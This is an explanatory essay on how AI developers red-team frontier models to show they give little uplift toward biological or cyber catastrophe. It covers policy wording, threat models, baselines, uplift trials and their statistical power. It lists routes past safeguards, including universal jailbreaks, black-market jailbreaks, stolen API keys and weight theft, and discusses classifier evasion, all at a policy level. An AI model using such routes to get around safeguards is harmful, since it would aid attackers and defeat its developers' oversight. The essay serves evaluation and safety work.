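# Red-teaming to show that a released AI model does not greatly help people cause catastrophic harm

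## What the red team is asked to show

Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it as an adversary would. Armed forces and computer-security firms practiced it long before AI companies existed. Developers of the most capable AI models now use it to gather evidence, before they release a model, that the model will not greatly help anyone carry out a biological attack or a major cyber attack, or cause another catastrophe on that scale.

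The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set conditions for training and releasing the company's Claude models. For a model with dangerous abilities, the policy required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that would greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with the other tools available to them. Anthropic dropped that sentence when it rewrote the policy in 2026, but the newer wording reuses most of its parts, and the old sentence is easier to analyze.

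### The basic terms in a harmless case

Suppose a newspaper runs a prize crossword and also offers its readers an AI assistant, which must not help contestants win. Contestants already have dictionaries and search engines. These are the *baseline*, the tools and information an attacker would have without the model. If a contestant solves 20 clues with the baseline alone and 35 with the assistant added, the assistant's *uplift* is 15 clues. To learn how large the uplift could get, the newspaper tests an *unsafeguarded model*, which is the same assistant without its refusals and filters (developers also call it "helpful-only" or "pre-mitigation"). Before the test, the editors write down a *capability threshold*, such as enabling an average reader to finish the grid, and agree that an assistant above it needs stronger protection.

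That protection comes from *safeguards*, which are any measures that keep a user from getting a harmful answer. They include training the assistant to refuse, banning accounts, vetting users, and running a *classifier*, a separate AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks the ones it judges to be about the puzzle. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. A jailbreak that gives away only 14 across is a nuisance, but a *universal jailbreak*, which works on most of the clues, ruins the contest.

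The newspaper hires *red-teamers*, who play cheating contestants and earn a bonus for each success. Editors count the correct, specific details in each answer the red-teamers extract. They compare this count, called a *rubric score*, with the score of the assistant without safeguards. The newspaper then assembles a *safety case*, a structured argument that the assistant is safe enough to offer during the contest, with evidence for each step. It also publishes a *system card* describing the tests and the assistant's abilities and safeguards.

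### The criterion in its parts

A red team can imitate attackers only after someone has decided who those attackers are. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic set its 2024 threshold at significant help to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. A red team for that threshold needs roughly the skills and resources such people could have, including any jailbreaking skill they could learn or get from others. If the team is less capable than they are, its failure is weak evidence that they would fail too.

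Realistic access means that the red team attacks the product as customers use it, with the safeguards on. Anthropic applied the criterion to every generally accessible system, including both a chat website and an API, the interface through which other firms build on a model. A separate requirement covered models running in a partner company's environment. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or lets untrusted customers train it further without moderation, users can probably remove the safeguards. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that passing the test might then be "difficult or impossible". Trusted users could receive a version with fewer safeguards, provided that vetting, access controls and monitoring gave equivalent assurance.

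The word "consistently" allows for an occasional leak. One good answer is rarely enough to get a person through a long technical project, but a method that works on many questions might be. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a related argument from May 2025: the company's scenarios in which people with basic training get help with weapons involve large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. The red team therefore needs to use a range of questions and try each successful attack on the others.

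Experts have to judge how much the information helps, because a reply that sounds alarming may be wrong, and a correct one may be too vague to act on. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) listed "sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail, and frequency" as the qualities to judge. The 2024 sentence has only "greatly increases", with no number, but it adds a comparison with "other available tools". The test therefore needs a baseline, and a fact that the model repeats from a textbook counts for little.

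"Highly unlikely" also has no number attached. In the same footnote, Anthropic said it was not fixing the hours of red-teaming, the level of access or the pass-fail criteria, because a principled threshold for passing would depend on other things, such as how well the company monitors use and how quickly it responds to jailbreaks. This is reasonable, since a jailbreak that takes a skilled attacker two weeks to find is less worrying if the developer closes it the next day than if it stays open for months. But it also means that the developer designs the test and decides what counts as passing, and that identical red-team results could support release at one company and count against it at another.

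### Two arguments for release

A developer can defend a release in two ways. An *inability case* is the argument that the model lacks the dangerous ability, whatever an attacker tries. A *mitigation case* is the argument that the model has or may have the ability, but safeguards keep attackers from using it. Developers use red-teaming for both, but test a different version of the model for each.

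Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's staff had to build an inability case in four steps:

1. Map the most likely and most consequential routes to harm, saying who would act, how, and where the model's help would matter.
2. Run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a low score reflects the model and not a fault in the test.
3. Try to draw the ability out with the resources a realistic attacker would have, such as further training, expert prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages).
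4. Forecast, informally, how far more training and better techniques will raise the results before the next full round of testing.

Red-teaming belongs mainly to the third step, where the team tests the model without its safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that attackers might find a jailbreak or steal the weights, so testers can't tell from a refusal what attackers could eventually get. Anthropic had already pointed out in 2023 that a model trained to be harmless may refuse a dangerous task it is able to do, so its test score makes it look less dangerous than it is.

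Half-hearted testing produces the same false comfort. In an October 2024 review posted on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking several answers and keeping the best. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But ordinary users can apply these techniques, so an inability case built without them is weaker than it looks.

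If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It expected that there might be a long period in which it could neither show that models were close to the threshold nor rule out the danger. A developer can therefore move from an inability case to a mitigation case without proof that its model is dangerous.

For a mitigation case, the red team attacks the whole deployed system. In the plan Anthropic published in October 2024, that system had four layers: controls on who gets which version, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that examines conversations more closely, and procedures for detecting jailbreaks and patching them quickly. The last two can work after an answer has reached the user, so they need separate evidence if the red-team exercise records only whether the answer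 got through. The 2024 policy had seven requirements for deployment, including red-teaming, rapid remediation and monitoring.

Testing the model without safeguards shows what an attacker would gain if every safeguard failed, which gives the people testing the safeguards a baseline for judging partial breaks. If red-teamers get past the classifier but receive much worse answers than the unsafeguarded model gives, the safeguards have still reduced how much the model helps them.

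Most red-teaming has the simpler aim of finding faults so that someone can repair them, and a team that finds none has produced little of value. Anthropic still uses red-teaming in this way to improve its classifiers. Under the criterion, however, a failed attack is evidence for release. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its higher safety levels might require a demonstrated inability to elicit catastrophic risks, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

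A developer that wants its model to pass has some reason to hire mediocre attackers, or to give good ones too little time, whereas one that wants to find faults has every reason to hire the best available. The team's skill, hours, pay and access are therefore part of the evidence, and a report of "no successful attacks" that omits them is close to worthless.

### From the 2023 clause to the 2026 rewrite

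The first version of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. At the third level, Anthropic would not deploy a model until the model could "successfully pass red-teaming", which meant that world-class experts, working with prompt engineers, had to attack the deployment thoroughly and fail. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours per topic, from people who specialized in that threat. It also raised the possibility of controlled experiments in which people with about as much expertise as real attackers work with and without the model.

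The 2024 version replaced these measures of effort with a required result. Anthropic explained in its changelog that less prescriptive requirements would let it adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the people who judge whether attackers are "highly unlikely" to succeed, whereas they could check whether specialists had spent sixty hours on a topic.

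Two revisions followed in 2025. They changed the thresholds around the red-teaming clause, but the changelog lists no change to the clause itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) separated help for people with basic training from substantial help for moderately resourced state programs, and Anthropic expected the second kind of help to require stronger safeguards.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic mainly cited a collective-action problem in which one developer pauses to build safety measures, others continue, and those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It also stopped defining future safeguards by a fixed list of controls, which it had found "overly rigid". The policy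 now describes the argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument should address. The table compares version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, with the two earlier wordings.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | No profile in the clause; world-class experts play the part | "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" | "individual users and relatively small teams"; well-resourced groups too where novel weapons are concerned |
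| What the safeguards must prevent | Information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse" | Information that greatly increases attackers' ability | Users becoming "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" |
| Reliability of the attack | Frequency is one of the qualities to judge | Attackers cannot "consistently" succeed | Safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" |
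| Amount of red-teaming | Many dozens of expert hours per topic | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Standing | Condition of deployment | Condition of deployment | Industry recommendation that Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee |

Much of the substance therefore survives, but its status has changed. Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include red-teaming, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks) and intelligence about threats. Passing a red-team test is no longer a stated condition of release. This brings the company's own plan close to a bare commitment to perform red-teaming, which Anthropic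 rejected in 2023 as too little.

The subject of the claim has also changed. The 2024 sentence was about what information a red team extracts, which the team can observe directly, while the 2026 recommendation is about how likely people are to cause a catastrophe. That likelihood also depends on how many people try, how soon they give up and what they can do with the answers. Anthropic now argues about risk at that level in periodic documents such as its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, with red-teaming as one source of evidence.

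Anthropic has also set a goal for the strength of its red team. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method that would match or beat all its bug bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the goal was completed on October 6, 2026, after a comparison between an automated system and the bounties that ran against its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September. Anthropic judged the comparison itself. A failed attack by a better red team is stronger evidence that the classifiers work, but the goal covers only the ability to find jailbreaks and sets no limit on how many may be found.

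Other developers specify the result they require. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires internal approval of a safety case before general release of a model that has reached a "critical capability level".

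## The attacker, the access and the comparison

A threat model is an account of who might attack, by what route, and where an AI model would help them. Before red-teaming starts, the developer has to turn this into a test specification that covers whom to hire, what they should try to extract, what access they get, how long they have, and which baseline to compare the results with. If the specification describes the wrong attacker, even a skilled and well-paid red team will produce evidence about an attacker who is not a concern.

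### From threat model to test

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this step for a hypothetical developer. The developer starts with a broad category, such as offensive hacking, and tests the model without safeguards to narrow this to a specific route, such as writing a computer virus. Specialists in that threat then write harmful requests representative of what a person taking that route would need to ask. The red team tries to get useful answers to those requests with the safeguards on.

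The attacker in the example is a novice working alone, with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. A project counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. Red-teamers therefore get whatever such a person could reach, including the internet, other AI models, a cash budget, and jailbreaks that people post online or sell on black markets. They know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will know after release. Because a real attacker may keep trying for months, the developer also keeps the red team searching while the model is in use.

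Clymer and colleagues make the red team's job easier than the attacker's where the test can't match the attacker exactly. Red-teamers may tackle the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas someone building a weapon needs answers in the order the work requires. The developer also hires people for their jailbreaking skill, which most novices lack.

The set of requests is harder to get right. When a category contains many routes to harm, no list can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work, so that a user who can't get help with these is unlikely to get help with the rest. Someone still has to justify that inference with data or expert judgment, and outsiders may be unable to check it. Anthropic withholds the details of its threat models to avoid making misuse more likely (*Activating AI Safety Level 3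 Protections*, 2025). This is a good reason, but without those details readers can't tell whether the test questions match the routes to harm.

### The attackers that developers name

Anthropic's 2025 threshold for people with basic technical training was named CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and later CB-1. It now covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A second threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026, and it now describes a well-resourced team that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each field, High and Critical.

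| Threshold or example | Attacker | What the model would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with, for example, undergraduate science or engineering degrees | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs | Developing new weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |
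| Clymer and colleagues | A lone novice with under $30,000 | Large-scale harm by one chosen route |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or the model itself with laboratory equipment | An expert creates a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the production cycle without human help |
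| OpenAI, High, cyber | No specific profile | Automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | No specific profile; the model needs little or no human direction | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |

Testing whether a model helps a novice requires a different red team from testing whether it helps a team of recent PhDs. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. A red team that imitates a student with a laptop can't provide evidence that safeguards meet that standard, however long it works. A suitable red team would need specialists who can recognize a valuable answer to an advanced question, and enough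 money to try expensive attacks.

Some of the profiles are also too loose to test against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that the wording of OpenAI's High level for biology could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. An experiment with a few dozen volunteers could detect help that works for nearly everyone, but would almost certainly miss help that works for one person in 10,000, which could still matter if enough people try.

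At OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability, the attacker's skill hardly matters because the model does the work, so evaluators have to give the model tools, time and a target and see what it can do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the smallest set of abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed these definitions to the threats that need the strictest handling. In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels for significant risks that less capable models pose. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but not yet cyberattacks, so testers have to look for smaller harms from those threats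 than from cyberattacks.

A word like "novice" also doesn't separate knowledge of a subject from skill with chatbots. Someone who knows no biology may be very good at manipulating chatbots, or may copy a method from someone who is. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity has separate scores for whether the answers help experts or only beginners in hacking, and for how much skill with language models a person needs to use the jailbreak. A test for novice attackers should therefore limit what the red team knows about weapons more than what it knows about jailbreaking.

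### Ways of reaching the model

Most attackers would begin with an app or an API account, as ordinary customers do, and could face bans and identity checks. Clymer and colleagues include both in their hypothetical system, so a novice who loses an account has trouble opening another and attracts suspicion by trying. A red team with unlimited fresh accounts has better access than this novice, while a team with a single account it can't replace may have worse access.

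Large developers also sell their models through other companies' cloud platforms. The model is the same there, but the surrounding software may differ, and an attacker can choose the platform with the weakest safeguards. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used consistent classifiers and uniform access controls in every environment, with some technical differences in slower monitoring and in its response to jailbreaks. A red-team result from the company's own API applies to a partner's platform only to the extent that the safeguards are the same. Safeguards can also fail without an attack. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) treats an outage of the classifier that checks answers as worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak is available, if the model answers dangerous questions during the outage.

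Customers who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, have much more control over it than prompting gives them, so tests that use only prompts can't establish what they will do with it. OpenAI says that capability tests should match the access it expects attackers to have, so evaluators should fine-tune a model if the company plans to publish its weights. It also treats offering fine-tuning for an existing model as a reason to reopen the assessment, if this makes the earlier reports inapplicable.

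Anthropic exempts organizations it has vetted from certain classifier blocks, and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. An attacker with realistic access might therefore also have an API key (the credential that identifies a customer's software) stolen from one of these organizations. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys and for markets that sell them.

Exemptions matter especially in cybersecurity, where a criminal and a tester hired by the target may make identical requests. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorization. For its Fable 5 model, it planned to block high-risk requests of this kind, even from professional testers, until it had better ways to restrict access to people it knew to be legitimate.

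An attacker who steals a model's weights does not need a jailbreak, so the risk depends partly on which thieves the developer expects to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats covered by the security standard for its CBRN-3 models. For novel weapons, its 2026 recommendations call for much stronger security, roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND. Attackers do not need to steal weights that have been published, and Google DeepMind allows for publication if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

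### Why a long project needs a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's test in May 2025 was based on a judgment about how much help a person with basic training would need. The company consulted the professional services firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and experts at a workshop organized by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic concluded that the most worrying projects would take weeks to months, and that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over that time.

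The reason is that the work, as Anthropic describes it, demands knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and often depends on one or more bottleneck steps. When something goes wrong, a novice has to go back to the model and ask why. If a project needs 40 answers and each takes three hours of fresh jailbreaking, the attacker has 120 hours of extra work. If a single jailbreak works for all 40 and someone has already posted it online, there is almost no extra work.

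Anthropic therefore focused on "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which also leave the model's answers nearly as specific, detailed and correct as they would have been without safeguards. Effectiveness and universality are both matters of degree. A method that works on most questions but produces muddled answers may waste the time of a novice, who can't easily spot the errors.

The weak step is the assumption that weeks of work would involve weeks of conversation with the model. An attacker might get a detailed plan in a short time and then carry it out without the model. Anthropic admitted that it had no confident view of how likely this was. It argued that somebody with weeks to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing advice, and it provisionally left shorter interactions out of its main analysis. But even if continuing advice is better for the attacker, a short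 interaction might still be enough.

The assumption affects how reassuring fast repairs are. Anthropic expected that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than about one day in five to ten. If they were available that often, somebody who needs help throughout a 60-day project would have it on about 6 to 12 days, and perhaps on none of the days when the work goes wrong. Somebody who needs only a single long session would have to wait about a week.

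Clymer and colleagues run into the same difficulty. Their hypothetical developer gives itself a month to correct a deployment once the estimated risk starts to rise too far, which could work against an attacker who needs months but not one who needs days. They leave fast-moving threats as an open problem and say that this kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm. Hacking may often work this way. In its cyber proposal, Anthropic says that a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, can justify a more severe rating for a jailbreak, even a narrow or unreliable one.

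The May 2025 analysis also concentrated on particular weapons. Anthropic's classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch, although the CBRN-3 threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was lower against approaches it had not focused on, but it considered them less likely. It read its policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths, but not strong assurance about every other path. These priorities seem fair for a first set of classifiers, but a reader who sees that a model passed "CBRN" red-teaming would naturally assume wider coverage.

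### Seven routes to persistent help

Under these assumptions, Anthropic described seven ways in which an attacker could get persistent or otherwise significant help from a protected model:

1. Find an effective universal jailbreak through an ordinary web search. Anthropic considered this the most important route, because many such jailbreaks already worked on models without classifiers. It expected its classifiers to make them rare and its repairs to make them short-lived.
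2. Discover a universal jailbreak alone and keep it secret. The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters, other red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks publicly.
3. Get a secret jailbreak from someone else, perhaps on a black market. The seller would have to avoid customers who might report it for a reward, and the buyer would run an added risk of detection.
4. Exploit a trusted user's exemption, either by passing the vetting or by stealing an approved customer's credentials.
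5. Steal the weights and run a private copy without the safeguards.
6. Use a copy that another thief has stripped of safeguards and made widely available. The thief would have to distribute it without Anthropic noticing and getting it shut down.
7. Get significant help without doing any of these things, for instance through innocent-looking questions that inform the dangerous work. Anthropic relied on classifiers designed to catch this.

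The argument against secret jailbreaks depends on other people finding the same ones. If there are many different jailbreaks to find, bounty hunters could report dozens and still miss the one an attacker is using. Anthropic had found that training a classifier against one type of jailbreak could also protect against types it had never seen. This finding strengthens the argument but doesn't show how many undiscovered jailbreaks remain.

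A red team that works through prompts can cover only part of this list. It can search for universal jailbreaks, and it can try innocent-looking questions if its instructions reward doing so. It can't establish whether a criminal would pass customer vetting or whether a thief could copy the weights, so the developer needs separate evidence from security tests and checks of its vetting process. If that evidence is poor, strong evidence that the classifiers resist attack adds little to the overall case.

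### Which tools to compare with

These routes matter only if the model gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, and whether it does depends on the year used for comparison. For its High biological level, OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic used the sorts of tools attackers would have had in 2023. This is stricter than the phrase "other available tools" in Anthropic's 2024 criterion suggests, because it ignores tools that became available after 2023. The current definition of CB-2 also uses the best AI models of 2023 as its comparison.

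The difference between a 2021 and a 2023 baseline matters because ChatGPT was released in between. If an early chatbot could explain something, a newer model's explanation of it may count as uplift under OpenAI's 2021 baseline but not under Anthropic's 2023 baseline. Two companies could therefore run the same trial on the same model and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

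A baseline can also change over time. In its 2026 cyber proposal, Anthropic measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools that attackers have at the time of the assessment, including vulnerability scanners, public hacking software and comparable AI models. It gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find the flaw at that time, when by assumption no other tool could, the gain to the attacker would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

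This is the right result for Log4Shell, because the information that helped attackers also reached defenders, who could patch their systems. But the example favors a moving baseline because software can be patched quickly, and biology has no equivalent. If attackers become able to learn a dangerous procedure from a rival's model, their baseline rises, but the population is no better protected.

A baseline that rises with each release can therefore hide a cumulative increase in risk. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2023. Companies then release five models, each of which adds one percentage point to that chance, and each company compares its model only with the one before. Under a rule that allows an increase of one point, every release passes. After the fifth, the novice's chance is 6%, six times the original figure. Measured against a fixed 2023 baseline, the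 increase would have been five points, and someone would have had to justify it.

There is still a serious argument for the moving comparison. If attackers can switch to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, withholding this one does little to stop them and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Google DeepMind takes this into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, reasoning in its framework that a release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Fixed baselines also cause problems as they age. Researchers who measure uplift have to keep the comparison group away from AI tools that most people now use, and a model may exceed the threshold while adding nothing to what is freely available.

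A moving baseline is suited to deciding whether a particular release or jailbreak makes things worse today, but a fixed one is needed to find out how much danger AI has added altogether. Anthropic now promises to assess the absolute risk from its models and, when it relies on the comparison, their marginal contribution. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies heavily on the argument that its own share is small, it must publish an analysis of competitors' models and safeguards. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must then approve the report.

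OpenAI may reduce its required safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI judges that increase against a baseline that already includes the risk the other developer's release added.

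## Measuring how much the unsafeguarded model helps

Once a developer has chosen an attacker and a baseline, it can measure uplift in a controlled experiment, usually called an uplift trial. Researchers give one group the model and another group only the baseline tools, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies improvement, which the evidence does not always support. A model can also make no difference or mislead its users.

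### How an uplift trial runs

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused. The trial is also a good example of the method.

Researchers first recruit people who resemble the attacker in the ways that matter for the task. Hong and colleagues wanted novices, so they accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of the 153 people they enrolled, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences. Some organizations instead use their own employees, or only people with security clearances. According to the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many of the attackers they represent.

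The next step is to assign people to groups at random. If volunteers could choose, the most able might all pick the same group, and their ability would look like an effect of the model. An independent statistician assigned 77 of Hong's participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, after all of them took the same four-hour course on using language models. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but filters blocked language models, including the AI summaries on search pages. The AI group could use the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

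The task should resemble a difficult part of the attack without being dangerous itself. Hong and colleagues set five laboratory tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and no teaching apart from safety training. Before work began, the researchers registered their main measure, whether a person completed all three core tasks, so they could not choose a more striking one after seeing the results.

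Graders should not know which group produced the work. In this trial, two couriers collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. But participants know which group they are in, and someone disappointed to be without AI may try less hard. For written work, graders usually use a rubric to count correct steps and serious errors.

Finally, the researchers compare the groups' success rates as a ratio or a difference. If 10% of the internet group and 20% of the AI group succeed, the model has doubled the success rate and added ten percentage points. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is also a doubling, but it adds only 0.1 percentage points. A report that gives only the ratio therefore leaves out much of the information needed to estimate risk.

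### Trials that end in a written plan

Most public studies of human uplift in biology have had participants produce plans or information rather than do laboratory work. Such studies are cheaper and quicker, and nobody has to handle biological materials.

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. According to a comparison of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, the control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic contracted the participants through SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In its *System card* (2025), Anthropic concluded from this trial and several other tests that it could not rule out enough uplift to require its third level of safeguards,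 so it released the model with them.

An April 2026 system card from Anthropic describes a later, more demanding trial of Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs, none of whom had worked on weapons or biodefense, each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

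| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview with software tools and no biologist | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But none of them produced a complete protocol. The best had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four.

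Anthropic had decided to call the result notable only if protocols averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the 18 possible. If each failure had an independent 10% chance of occurring, about 15% of protocols would contain none. At the observed average of 4.3, less than 1% would. Real failures are not independent, because someone who understands the work avoids many of them at once, but a set of protocols averaging close to 1.8 would probably include some with no critical failures.

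The differences between models are harder to interpret. Biologists made more critical errors with Opus 4.6 than a different group did with the older Opus 4.5. The change of participants may explain this, as may the schedule, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the other groups had three. The gap of 1.0 between the two older models is almost as large as the 1.3 by which Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.5, so the results are not a precise measure of progress from one model to the next.

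In another trial, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe, and outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if at least one plan was substantially improved by the model, could credibly be carried out, and stood out from the results of earlier models. No plan met all three criteria. Even the highest-rated plan had technical gaps, and the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

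### Why ten people are too few

In a small study, an apparent doubling of the success rate can easily come from luck. Suppose two people out of ten succeed with the internet alone, and four out of ten succeed with the model. If the model had no effect, and these six people would have succeeded in either group, dividing the twenty at random would still put four or more of the six in the model group about 31% of the time.

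A small trial can easily miss a real doubling in people's chance of success. If the model raises each person's chance from 20% to 40%, a trial with ten people per group has only about a 13% chance of producing a statistically significant result, assuming a one-sided exact test with the usual 5% cutoff.

A trial's *power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least 95% power for the smallest effect that would matter for safety, on the grounds that missing a model that helps someone past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. It also says that underpowered designs dominate the literature. By the standard approximation, detecting a rise from 20% to 40% with 95% power takes about 110 people in each group, and detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 600.

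Rubric scores help because a score of 60 out of 96 gives more information than the word "failed". Even with rubric scores, researchers with ten people per group have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeds about one standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the groups' averages would have to differ by about 17. Because small groups can reveal large differences, Anthropic could find a significant benefit from Mythos Preview with a control group of six, but it would probably have missed a moderate one.

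For a safety argument, the more useful number is the largest effect consistent with the data. If none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a rate that high would produce no successes about 5% of the time. If each biologist in the scenario trial had a 5% chance of producing a credible plan, all ten would fail about 60% of the time. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview does not reliably turn such people into capable planners, but it can't show that all but a very few would fail with the model's help.

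### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues recruited about 75 people per group because they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only 5 of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and 4 of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded.

The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people completed the work, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

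The trial was still informative about how often novices succeed. If the forecasters had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks, but only 4 did. This is strong evidence against the prediction that mid-2025 models would enable a quarter of novices to do this work in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models did not help.

The less demanding measures mostly favor the AI group. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with AI also completed this task about six days sooner. A cautious statistician would correct for the number of measures tested and so discount one favorable result among several,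 but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that safety researchers use such corrections leniently and report the results both with and without them.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, there is about an 85% probability that AI helps at all, and an effect much larger than a factor of two and a half is unlikely. The interval for the main result happens to have the same upper end, but it is for completing the core sequence and uses only the nine people who did so, while the combined estimate draws on all five tasks.

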